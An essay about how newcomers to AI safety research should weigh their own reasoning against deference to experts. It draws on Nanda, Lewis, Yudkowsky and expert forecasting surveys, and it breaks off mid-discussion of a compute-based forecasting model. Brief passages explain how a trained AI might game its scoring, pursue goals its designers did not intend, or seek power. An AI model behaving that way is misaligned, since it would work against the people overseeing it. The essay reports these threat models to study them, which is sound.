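# Inside views and deference in AI safety research

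## What an inside view is and why newcomers were told to form one

AI safety research tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Its main claims are about systems more capable than any that exist today, and people who have studied the subject for years disagree about how large the danger is and what would reduce it. Newcomers therefore have to decide how much to work out for themselves and how much to take from others. The usual advice has been to form an "inside view", meaning one's own model of why advanced AI might be dangerous and what would help.

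In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Neel Nanda describes how that advice affected him. Nanda works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. While entering the field, he heard that he needed to think for himself and not just work on something because smarter people cared about it. He took this to mean he had to work out alone whether AI safety was a real problem and which research directions were useful, and then work on the best one. He also thought he had to finish before he graduated, in case he took a permanent job on the wrong thing. Many clever people held contradictory views, so most of them had to be wrong, yet he believed he was supposed to find the right answer in his final year of university. He almost gave up on AI safety, with a career in quantitative finance as the safe alternative.

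No argument resolved this for Nanda. He took a year out after his degree and did three internships, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, DeepMind, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He also realised he could return to finance in a year or two if the work did not suit him. A researcher at OpenAI told him that he had also started without clear inside views and had developed them over time in a research environment. Nanda then joined Anthropic, though he was unsure it was his best option. A few months later he was glad of the choice, but he still reported big gaps in his understanding, where he was confused or relying on other people.

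His slides for a talk, *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, list the beliefs that caused the harm, including that a person can do nothing until they have figured everything out, that there is one true agenda to find, and that deferring to anyone on anything is forbidden. This is one man's recollection, and he describes himself as anxious and bad with uncertainty. But another newcomer also struggled, and wrote *How I failed to form views on AI safety* partly for others who find it hard to reach an opinion.

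### Four terms

Nanda concedes that "inside view" is a fuzzy concept. Roughly, he means a person's own clear model and argument that runs from basic, reasonable beliefs about the world to a conclusion such as "working on AI safety is important", without needing to rely on anyone's authority. For example, someone who can explain why an AI system trained to get high scores might learn to game the scoring, and why that would become more dangerous as the system grew more capable, has the beginnings of an inside view. If an experiment showed one of the steps to be false, they would know which of their conclusions were in doubt. Nanda links the idea to a "gears-level" model, a model of how the parts of a thing produce its behaviour.

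Deference is believing something, or acting on it, mainly because someone else believes it. For example, Nanda has not thought much about biosecurity and is happy to believe what Greg Lewis, who has, thinks about it. A person can also listen to an expert without deferring. If Nanda checked the steps of Lewis's argument and found them convincing, his belief would rest on the argument rather than on Lewis's opinion.

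An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own evidence and reasoning, before adjusting for what others think. For example, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI systems would not turn catastrophically against people even without further intervention by "longtermists", people who give great weight to the far future. According to the interview summary, this was his guess before taking other researchers' opinions into account. An inside view is the reasoning behind such an impression. Someone can have an independent impression with very little reasoning behind it, such as a hunch that AI will turn out fine.

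An all-things-considered view is the view someone holds after adjusting for what other people think. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning gives 90%, and she then learns that several colleagues whose judgement she trusts as much as her own say 60%. She might settle on something like 75%. Her own model still gives 90%, and she can still tell people what it implies, but she no longer relies on it alone. Nanda tries hard to form views through his own reasoning, but makes big decisions on an all-things-considered view, which he expects to be more accurate.

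People in the field use "inside view" more loosely than these definitions do. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked researchers to answer from their internal model of the world and to avoid deferring to others, "their inside view so to speak". Strictly, that is a request for independent impressions, and some respondents may not have had a detailed model behind their answers.

### The other meaning of "inside view"

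In forecasting, "inside view" and "outside view" have a different meaning, which Nanda calls "Tetlockian", after the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and sets aside. A forecaster takes the outside view by looking up a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and the inside view by judging from the particulars of the case. For AI risk, asking how often new technologies have wiped out a species like ours is taking the outside view, while reasoning from how AI systems learn and what goals they might develop is taking the inside view.

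The two senses have opposite reputations. Forecasters generally think the outside view does better, because intuitions about particular cases are badly calibrated. In the rationality community, the circle around AI safety where Nanda heard the advice, he found a general feeling that inside views are good and outside views are bad.

The two senses of "inside view" also classify people differently. A student who collects the historical cases herself, works out a base rate and concludes that AI risk is small has taken an outside view in the forecasting sense. But she has an inside view in Nanda's sense, because she hasn't relied on anyone's authority. A student who believes in AI risk because a famous researcher tells a story about it is deferring, even if the story is detailed. It is safer to use "base rate" for the forecasters' idea and "deference" for Nanda's, and to keep "inside view" for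 a model that a person can reason with themselves.

### A matter of degree

Nobody has a complete inside view. In his slides, Nanda caricatures the two extremes and calls both ridiculous. One is a person who has an argument from first principles and fully understands every step and all its implications. The other is a person who thinks AI safety matters because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the danger, says so, and who feels no need to know more. In his follow-up post, *Concrete advice for forming inside views on AI safety* (2022), Nanda uses the example of AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some very high level of capability. Understanding them properly would require knowledge of economics, computer hardware, international relations, technology financing, deep learning and politics, and he guesses that no one alive is close to expert in all of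 these.

His own beliefs moved along this scale. He began with something like "AGI seems scary because intelligence is important and smart people think this matters", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person in every area. Later he could explain why it might be dangerous. Training adjusts a neural network step by step until it does well on some objective. The resulting network might pursue goals of its own, and those goals might differ from the objective its designers had in mind. It could then have a reason to seek power, since power helps with most goals.

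That is a much better story, and people can argue with it. But Nanda points out that it still relies heavily on trust. He was taking others' word that AGI will arrive at all, that deep learning will produce it, that networks could really have inner goals of this kind, and that they would have an incentive to seek power. He still counts the change as progress, because he can now see each of these claims and examine it separately.

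The follow-up post turns this into a method, which he calls zooming in. Start with a large claim, such as that it is valuable to work on reducing the risk from AGI, and break it into smaller ones:

- AGI will probably arrive within 50 years.
- By default it will likely want to do something catastrophic.
- If it wants to, it will likely succeed.
- Something people can do today would make this less likely.

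The next step is to break up those claims too. His slides divide the claim about arrival into three: that a good enough language model would amount to human-level intelligence, that current techniques will keep improving with more computing power and data, and that there will be enough computing power by 2070. Each new claim is a smaller black box than the original. Two years earlier, Buck Shlegeris had similarly recommended mapping the steps in an argument that one has not yet checked.

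A commenter on the follow-up post proposed supplementing the method by measuring how large the tree of claims can grow before a person has to defer on one. The commenter claimed an inside view on one way of forecasting AI, which compares the computation needed with that of the human brain, but admitted taking the figures on the growth of computing power from others. I doubt anyone would call that a failure to think independently.

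### Three questions that get mixed up

Whether a researcher should defer to others depends on the question, and there are at least three. The first is whether advanced AI could be catastrophic. The second is which research agenda would help, where an agenda is a set of linked projects that share assumptions about the problem and its solution. The third is how to run a given project, including which experiment to do next, which unexpected results to investigate, and when to stop.

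A person's own view can be much more developed on some of these questions than on others. When Nanda joined Anthropic, he understood some of the argument for the danger but also relied heavily on other people's beliefs. His choice of agenda was a bet. On interpretability itself, he set out to learn as much as he could of how his mentor, Chris Olah, thought, and to build on it. In the follow-up post, he recommends this unevenness. He argues that an interpretability researcher needs a view of how to make progress in interpretability, and how that might affect the risk, much more than a view on timelines.

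Shah (2021), in *FAQ: Advice for AI alignment researchers*, similarly distinguishes research leads, who generate agendas, from research helpers, who mostly carry out projects that leads propose. A helper can leave the choice of agenda to the lead and still need good judgement about the experiment they are running.

It is also easier to know whom to trust on some of the three than on others. A newcomer told to "believe the experts" on whether AI could be catastrophic has very little to go on. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers to the same question. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. A newcomer could defer to the median or to whichever researcher seems wisest, but choosing between those already takes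 some independent judgement. On how to run a project, by contrast, a newcomer can often defer to a colleague who has done it before.

Much of the disagreement about inside views comes from confusing three questions, which are whether AI could be catastrophic, which research agenda to choose, and how to run a project. The claim that good research can't be done on borrowed beliefs is plausible about running a project. It is much less plausible about whether AI could be catastrophic, since a person might do careful, original work on a problem whose importance they took on trust. Deferring to cleverer people who have thought about it for longer is reasonable when judging the size of the danger, but it doesn't help a researcher decide what to do when an experiment fails. How a researcher thinks catastrophe would come about ought to affect which agenda they choose, and the agenda's purpose ought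 to affect which results they follow up. Even so, an argument that settles one of these questions may leave the others open.

### The advice and the reasons for it

*How and why should I form my own views about AI safety?*, a page on the introductory website AISafety.info, calls forming an inside view "the standard advice" for aspiring researchers, and for policymakers, grantmakers and anyone else making strategic decisions about AI risk. It argues that opinions are largely unfounded unless they rest on a model of how things might go wrong and what success would look like. People who act on unfounded opinions can put years into work that was never going to matter, or do harm while meaning well. A person with a model has some chance of noticing that they are working on the wrong thing. This argument is mostly about choosing what to work on and barely addresses how to run a project. The page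 also recommends Nanda's post, which describes how badly the same advice can go.

In the comments under *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), the alignment researcher who writes as TsviBT recalls telling dozens of newcomers in person, between roughly 2016 and 2019, to stop trying so hard to defer and instead become experts on the key questions, even at great effort. His more recent advice, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), assumes that readers already defer on many important questions, which he calls normal and necessary. He tells them to find out where they defer and gradually undo it by doubting and investigating. He addresses this only to people attempting the hardest technical problems, a much smaller audience than "anyone making strategic decisions".

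Training programmes also have an interest in whether applicants have formed their own views, but this is hard to test. MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people with mentors in each cohort, wants applicants who are working on AI safety for the right reasons. According to its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, MATS scored applicants for the summer 2026 cohort on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering. An applicant could score well by thinking hard about the risks, or by having read people whose ranking resembles the reference.

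Nanda gives four reasons why someone might want an inside view, and he does not find them equally good.

Nanda's first reason for forming an inside view is accuracy. True beliefs matter to anyone trying to have an impact, and it is easy to trust the wrong people. He is "pretty unconvinced" by this, because it does not seem hard to find people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem for longer, and he can average several of their views. His next reason is the health of the community. Someone whose view is worse than the best researchers' may still notice something they have missed, because the errors are in different places. Forming inside views also helps to prevent information cascades, in which each person believes something because the people before them seemed to believe it. Nanda accepts this reason but would not give it more than 5% of his effort.

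The third is motivation, because it is hard to work on something you don't believe in. This matters a great deal to him, though he presents it as a fact about his own psychology that may not hold for others. The last is research quality. Good research requires intuitions about why the work matters and what is really going on, and these guide the many small decisions a researcher makes each day. He thinks this is very important, but warns that it is separate from whether the agenda is useful, since the same is true of pure mathematics.

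Nanda ranks motivation first among the things he cares about, then research quality and impact equally, with the health of the community far behind. He does not list accuracy by name. This fits poorly with the standard advice, which mainly argues that people without their own models will hold unfounded opinions and act on them. Nanda's follow-up post has a section headed "Inside Views are Overrated". The reader who proposed the measure of depth objected to the emphasis there, replying that the point of an inside view is to improve research, whether or not it improves accuracy.

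Others have argued about this since at least 2020, and few of them take an extreme position. In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), Buck Shlegeris worried about two bad cultures, one in which people are embarrassed to admit that an argument hasn't persuaded them and one in which they are looked down on for believing something on trust. Nanda is the most sympathetic to deference of the writers here, and holds that some people need not form an inside view at all. TsviBT set out the main case against deference in *Dangers of deference* (2022), and John Wentworth, in *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (2023), urged people who feel like impostors to take the feeling seriously and build models of what works in their field and why. TsviBT's later posts grant that some deference is unavoidable and ask how to do it with less harm. Wei Dai objected in the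 comments that someone about to spend a career on AI risk could have become an expert on the strategic questions first. TsviBT answered that becoming an expert on even one of them would take at least a career.

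## Whether thinking for yourself gives more accurate beliefs than trusting experts

Nanda finds accuracy the least persuasive reason for forming an inside view. For the opposing case, he refers readers to Greg Lewis, whose opinions on biosecurity he is happy to adopt. Lewis argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of one other equally reliable person, and should give experts more weight than themselves. If he is right, a newcomer who wants the most accurate answer to whether AI could cause a catastrophe should find out what the experts think and believe that, whatever her own view of the arguments.

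### Lewis's argument

Lewis imagines two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They argue about one tree until each knows all the other's reasons. Adam still thinks there is an 80% chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice 40%. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either of them, so he should say 60%. If they had the same argument about ten thousand trees, the onlooker would make smaller errors by averaging their estimates than by always siding with Adam. Adam also knows that Beatrice is as reliable as he is, so he should say 60% too.

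Adam might object that the shape of the leaves gives him evidence the onlooker lacks. Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already takes that evidence into account. If Adam moves to 60% and then goes back up a little because of the leaves, he counts the evidence twice.

The gain from averaging grows with the number of people. When a crowd guesses how many sweets are in a jar, the errors partly cancel, and the average is usually closer than nearly all the individual guesses. In Lewis's simple model, the average of ten guesses has about a third of a single guess's error, and the average of a hundred has a tenth.

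An expert's opinion should count for more than a peer's. Lewis compares a layperson's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the atomic clock learns effectively nothing more from the sundial.

He thinks people often go wrong when they find an argument that looks decisive and don't ask why experts who know it are unconvinced. Students in an introductory economics class may think they have refuted the case for the minimum wage, yet a poll of 38 American economists found the economists fairly evenly divided on whether it puts low-skilled workers out of work. Similarly, someone who has just thought of switching off a dangerous AI should assume that AI safety researchers have thought of it too. A person with evidence that is new to the experts can publish it and see whether they change their minds.

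Lewis admits that only a minority of the philosophers who study disagreement hold views like his, so a modest person ought to defer to the majority and give up modesty. He has no complete answer to this problem, but he suggests that his opponents may only mean that people are entitled to keep their opinions, not that doing so makes their beliefs more accurate. He also makes an exception for beliefs about modesty itself.

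### How much averaging helps

The gain from averaging estimates depends on people making their mistakes independently. People guessing the number of sweets in a jar mostly do this. Experts on AI risk read the same papers and talk to one another, so they probably share some of their mistakes.

Some simple statistics show how much this matters. Suppose each expert's estimate misses the truth by a random amount, with no general tendency to be too high or too low. Call the average squared miss v, the error variance. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same one. Averaging n experts combines n variances of size v with n(n − 1) covariances of size rv, and divides the total by n². The average therefore has an error variance of

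v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Asking more experts shrinks only the second term. With ten experts and r = 0.6, the variance is 0.64v, so the ten give about as much information as one and a half independent experts.

A newcomer's estimate could be added to the experts'. Suppose hers is much worse than a single expert's, with an error variance of 4v, but its errors are uncorrelated with theirs. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so her estimate gets a weight of 0.64/(0.64 + 4), or about 14%. The combined estimate has a variance of about 0.55v.

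| Estimate | Error variance |
|---|---|
| One expert | 1.00v |
| Ten experts with unrelated errors | 0.10v |
| Ten experts, r = 0.6 | 0.64v |
| A thousand experts, r = 0.6 | 0.60v |
| Ten experts, r = 0.6, plus the newcomer at 14% | 0.55v |
| Ten experts, r = 0.6, plus the newcomer at 50% | 1.16v |

The newcomer's poor but independent view improves the estimate more than another 990 experts would. If she counts herself as an eleventh voice, with 9% of the weight, she does nearly as well, at 0.56v. But if she gives her own view more than about 28% of the weight, the estimate is worse than if she had relied on the experts alone. At 50%, it is worse than a single expert's answer.

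The result changes if she learned her view from one of the ten experts, taking over his errors and adding misunderstandings of her own. Her view then deserves no weight, because the average already includes his. Most newcomers are somewhere in between. They have read the same few introductions to AI risk as everyone else and added some thoughts from their own background. A former aircraft regulator, for example, may well have something to add on how companies behave under safety rules, but she is probably repeating what she read on how neural networks develop goals.

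These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured r for experts on AI risk or knows how noisy a newcomer's view is. If a newcomer's view is 25 times as noisy as an expert's, its best weight is 2.5% and the variance falls only to 0.62v. The statistics therefore support a weaker conclusion than Lewis's sundial analogy: thinking for oneself can make an estimate a little more accurate if the thinking is independent and gets little weight.

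Averaging probabilities can also lose evidence. Lewis gives an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney, in which two people estimate the probability that two hidden coins both show heads. Each person sees a different coin, finds that it shows heads, and reports one half. The average is one half, but both coins must be heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero. The two people can work this out only if they know that each report was based on a different coin. Experts on AI risk may also have different evidence, and averaging their probabilities won't combine it.

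Averaging people's opinions can also overcount some views if people have already adjusted to one another. Suppose Beatrice hears Adam's 80% and moves from 40% to 60%. If Charlie, whose own reasoning gives 40%, then averages everyone's stated opinions, he gets 60%, whereas the three independent impressions average about 53%, because he has counted Adam's view one and a half times. Lewis therefore recommends that people usually report their independent impressions in public and keep their all-things-considered views for their own decisions. Modesty, as he describes it, depends on other people continuing to form their own views.

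### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

In the same year, Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book about when a person can expect to do better than established experts. He argues that this depends on how the experts' opinions were formed. The stock market is very hard to beat because anyone who finds a wrong price can profit by trading on it, which corrects the price. Most institutions have no similar way of correcting errors. He sorts the causes of their failures into three kinds. The people who decide may not benefit from deciding well, the people who know may be unable to convince those who don't, or everyone may be stuck in a bad arrangement that no one can improve by changing alone.

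One of Yudkowsky's main examples is the Bank of Japan. He sided with economics writers who thought its monetary policy was far too tight, and he believes that what happened after the Bank changed course in 2013 proved them right. He had reason to think the Bank could be wrong for years, since its governors did not grow rich when Japan did. But he used his own judgement to decide which economists to believe, not to work out monetary policy by himself.

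His argument applies quite well to AI risk. A trader who was sure that AI would kill everyone could not collect on the bet, so no market will correct a mistaken consensus about extinction. Many of the people who know most about the technology are also paid by AI companies, which gives them an incentive to believe their work is safe. But a newcomer cannot work out from this which way the experts are wrong, or by how much.

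Lewis responds to this kind of argument by asking, "How are you better?" Economists may have political biases, but so do amateurs, who also know less economics. Most crackpots can explain why the establishment ignores them. Lewis thinks the best-known successful contrarians are like venture capitalists, whose bold guesses succeed more often than chance would predict but still usually fail. If a good contrarian disagreed with the consensus, he would become less confident in it but wouldn't adopt the contrarian's view.

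Yudkowsky thinks a rule designed to restrain crackpots may be a bad rule for everyone else. By analogy, people who are awake can know they are awake, even though people who are dreaming often don't know they are dreaming. This is a fair point about what a sensible person can know, but it helps a newcomer less, because she has to find out whether she is the sensible person or the crackpot, and both feel equally sure.

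He advises spending most of one's effort on the question itself and a smaller part on how well one's reasoning has worked, while tracking how often other people turn out to be right. He describes a disagreement with Anna Salamon over how to develop classes on rationality. She wanted to try rough versions on students early, and he thought she was wrong. An outsider would have trusted him, because he then had the more impressive record of teaching the subject, but she turned out to be right. Someone who favors deference could reply that they should both have asked an experienced teacher. In any case, they could settle the disagreement by trying out the classes, whereas nobody can test views about an AI catastrophe that way.

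Yudkowsky also suspects that modesty appeals to people partly because they doubt themselves and worry about status. Nanda felt pressure not to defer, because he saw deferring as low-status. Such motives are probably common on both sides and are weak evidence about who is more accurate.

Lewis and Nanda disagree less about new subjects than about old ones. Lewis concedes that some questions have few experts or none, as in his own work on global catastrophic biological risks, and that it can be hard to tell who the experts are. In the early 1940s, an explosives expert would probably have denied that a bomb could be many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while a physicist on the Manhattan Project would have said that it could. A person who wanted to defer had to see that the question was about physics. Lewis calls identifying the right experts an increasingly "insider-view-esque"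 exercise, and he thinks that at some point it becomes too unreliable for strong modesty to work well. He considers a compromise in which people work out for themselves which considerations bear on a question and take only the weights from experts. This is close to Nanda's method of breaking a large claim into smaller ones.

### Choosing whom to trust

AI risk has the same difficulty. Machine learning researchers know how AI systems work, safety researchers have thought longest about how those systems might go wrong, and forecasters have the most practice at estimating probabilities, but none of them has seen an AI catastrophe.

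In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and Salow (2021) define trusting someone completely as preferring to make any decision using that person's opinions instead of one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to always expecting the other person's estimates to be more accurate. This standard is demanding, and it is easier to meet on a narrow question than on AI risk as a whole.

Nanda likewise wants deference to be specific to a domain. He would trust a Cambridge mathematics professor about mathematics but not about how best to teach it, because the professor has probably never compared many ways of teaching. He asks whether a person would find out if they were wrong. He is reluctant to disagree with mathematicians, who discover whether their proofs work, but comfortable disagreeing with many moral philosophers, who get much less feedback. He also considers how hard someone has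 thought about the question and whether they take their own conclusion seriously.

If trust in experts should depend on how much feedback they get, AI safety researchers deserve a good deal of trust on whether a technique for interpreting neural networks works, because experiments can show that it doesn't. They deserve less trust on the probability of human extinction from AI, since no event so far could have shown that an estimate of 5% or 50% was wrong.

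Rice, in *Epistemic deference*, lists other ways to choose whom to trust. A person can look at someone's bets and predictions, at their work in a field the person knows well, or at whom other smart people trust. They can also pick a few steps of an argument at random and check those thoroughly. Random choice matters because an author is likely to put the most care into the steps that readers will notice. Someone without time to check a whole report on AI risk could check three of its claims in an afternoon and learn something about the rest.

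Rice also points out that deference need not be modest. A modest person averages the views of many people, but someone can also defer to a single person with extreme opinions. A newcomer who copies one researcher's estimate of a 95% chance of doom is far more confident of doom than the average expert.

### What a track record can show

Bets and predictions seem the fairest test, and there is now some evidence on how well they work. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on the threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

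Several of the results favour deference. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so an expert would have done well to believe it on these questions. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile, and would have done well to believe the experts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, though individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends.

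But both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Averaging more forecasts from these groups would not have helped, since most of the forecasters had made the same mistake.

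The organisers also found no relation between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. The most accurate quarter of participants did not differ noticeably from the others in their views of the danger. The sample of questions is small, and many were about things that change slowly. But for now, a good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks gives a newcomer little reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk over anyone else's.

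People have argued most about Yudkowsky's own record. By 2022 he was writing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, which frightened many newcomers. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that they should not defer to him more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. He gave six examples of what he regarded as overconfidence:

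- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected dangerous nanotechnology "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he thought that his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate he expected a few programmers with little computing power to build an AI that improved itself and quickly transformed the world. He thought it at least plausible that economic output would then rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week.
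- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had important gaps.
- In 2016 he relied heavily on a theorem about rational choice that later critics thought implied little about how AI systems would behave.
- As far as Garfinkel knew, he had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel thought only the first two examples were clear mistakes. He also warned that he had picked bad predictions on purpose and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. The list is decent evidence that Yudkowsky can be very confident and wrong, but it can't show that he is wrong more often than other people who made bold predictions over the same twenty years, because Garfinkel didn't collect theirs. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it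 more explicitly.

The most interesting replies were about what a track record should measure. One critic argued that even top experts with very good models of their field are often badly calibrated, meaning that things they call 90% likely happen much less than 90% of the time. The best-calibrated people may be those who always report an all-things-considered view, and they may understand the subject poorly. Yudkowsky may also be reporting what his own model implies, while others report figures they have already adjusted towards their colleagues' views. He would then look more overconfident than they do even if his model were as good as theirs. This critic thought it more useful to ask whether a person had been right about the direction of events and whether their view was coherent.

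Another commenter defended looking at people's past beliefs, mainly because they can be checked. He gave past beliefs 5 out of 10 for ease of checking and 3 out of 10 for predicting whether someone's advice will do good. He gave the likely effects of a person's past advice 7 for prediction but only 1 for ease of checking. The critic had given coherence 5 for prediction, but he gave it 2, because most people who count as experts already have coherent views and many of those views contradict each other. His scores and the critic's were quick guesses made in an argument, without supporting data.

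Both sides have a point, because people defer for different purposes. A newcomer who wants a probability of catastrophe should care a lot about calibration, and Garfinkel gives her good reason to discount an estimate close to 100%. If she wants to know which dangers to take seriously, she may do well to listen closely to someone who saw early that advanced AI might be dangerous, even if his probability estimates are poor.

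### Who becomes an expert on AI risk

Suppose a thousand students hear the same argument that AI could cause human extinction. Their estimates of the probability vary widely and average 5%. Only the fifty who are most alarmed go on to work on AI risk. Ten years later, a survey of experts on AI risk would probably find an average well above 5%, even if none of the fifty had learned anything since.

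Lewis discusses the same problem using the example of belief in God. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who have spent the longest on the arguments, are theists. They may have been persuaded by arguments that other philosophers don't know, or people who already believed may have been more likely to choose the subject. Lewis suspects that the second happens a good deal, and therefore gives the specialists' opinion less weight.

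Asking more people, the usual remedy, doesn't solve this problem. The formula for averaging assumed that experts didn't tend as a group to estimate too high or too low. If the way people enter a field gives them such a tendency, it remains in the average no matter how many of them a newcomer consults. Selection can also work in the other direction. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone is less likely to spend a career making it more capable, so AI researchers as a whole may be too relaxed about the risk.

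The estimates do differ as one would expect. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a private summit for leaders in existential risk work answered a survey. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median among the 1,321 AI researchers mentioned earlier was 5%. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

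The people at the summit may still be right. The arguments that led them to study the danger may be good ones, and they have had years since then to find the flaws. But a newcomer can't treat 59 worried experts as 59 separate pieces of evidence. It would help to know how many people looked hard at the arguments and left unconvinced, but surveys of experts don't include them.

### What experts thought in 2026

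The largest continuing effort to collect such opinions is LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its panelists answered questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

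They asked for separate estimates in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. The tournament's 2022 question about a catastrophe of the same size did not divide the future into scenarios.

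| Group | Date | Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 2.1% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | 12% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 2026 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 2026 | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about the danger may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel with those they gave nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

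The experts may still be underestimating AI progress. In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. A newcomer who defers to the panel on AI timelines should probably lean towards faster progress than its median forecast.

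Such panels' predictions are also easy to misread. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, and if that happened, expected it in 2050. This is a forecast about the panel's future opinion as well as about AI. The institute revised its first report on LEAP after readers found an error in how it presented a similar question.

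"Catastrophe" can also mean very different things. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study that asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. In this study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, losses of more than 100 billion US dollars, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts put all 24 risks above 5% even with practical safeguards. These figures are compatible with LEAP's much lower ones, because most events that cost 100 billion dollars kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

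The best-informed people disagree more than surveys show. The podcast host Rob Wiblin says most people in AI safety expect AI systems to end up with goals catastrophically different from ours unless researchers make a massive effort to prevent it.

Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is much less worried. In an interview Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah said there was "no particularly compelling argument" that this would happen by default. He found it plausible enough to work on, but not likely. Companies were then training models on tasks that lasted a week at most, and he thought this would teach a model to seek short-term rewards rather than pursue ambitious plans over years. He also expected to see problems coming, and thought researchers could already work on most of the underlying difficulties.

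Shah passes most of the tests for choosing whom to trust, and so do many of the people he disagrees with. They have worked on the subject for years, know how AI systems are made, and have staked their careers on it. Further discussion may not resolve such disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics and worried participants began roughly 20 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe, and neither group moved much towards the other. A figure midway between the two sides may be the most accurate one available to a newcomer, who has no good way to tell which side is right, even though few people on either side believe it.

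## What is lost when a belief is taken over without its reasons

A newcomer who settles on a figure midway between Shah's and his critics' can't do much with it, even if it is accurate, because she doesn't know what should raise or lower it. TsviBT lists this problem first in *Dangers of deference*. An opinion taken from someone else comes without the detail that produced it, so the person holding it can't act on it well or update it correctly on new evidence. Nearly half of his list is about groups, where people who defer to one another count the same evidence several times and make the same mistakes. The rest applies even to someone who defers alone, including the complaint that acting on a plan is discouraging when you don't see why it is good.

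### Two researchers with the same forecast

Suppose that in May 2026 Ruth and Omar both say that AGI will arrive within ten years. Omar says so because a forecaster he admires does. Ruth bases her prediction on a model of how computing power and algorithms drive progress.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built the model she uses. It predicts METR's "time horizon", which is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The horizon depends on how much computing power, or compute, goes into training a system, and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, and these need compute too. After a short period of adjustment, the model gives

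growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + k × growth of experimental compute)

Growth here means an exponential rate. The constant γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to extra compute or better algorithms, and k measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to growth in experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth of the horizon.

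The three researchers tested part of this on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family have nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of training compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, as the formula requires, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They called this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

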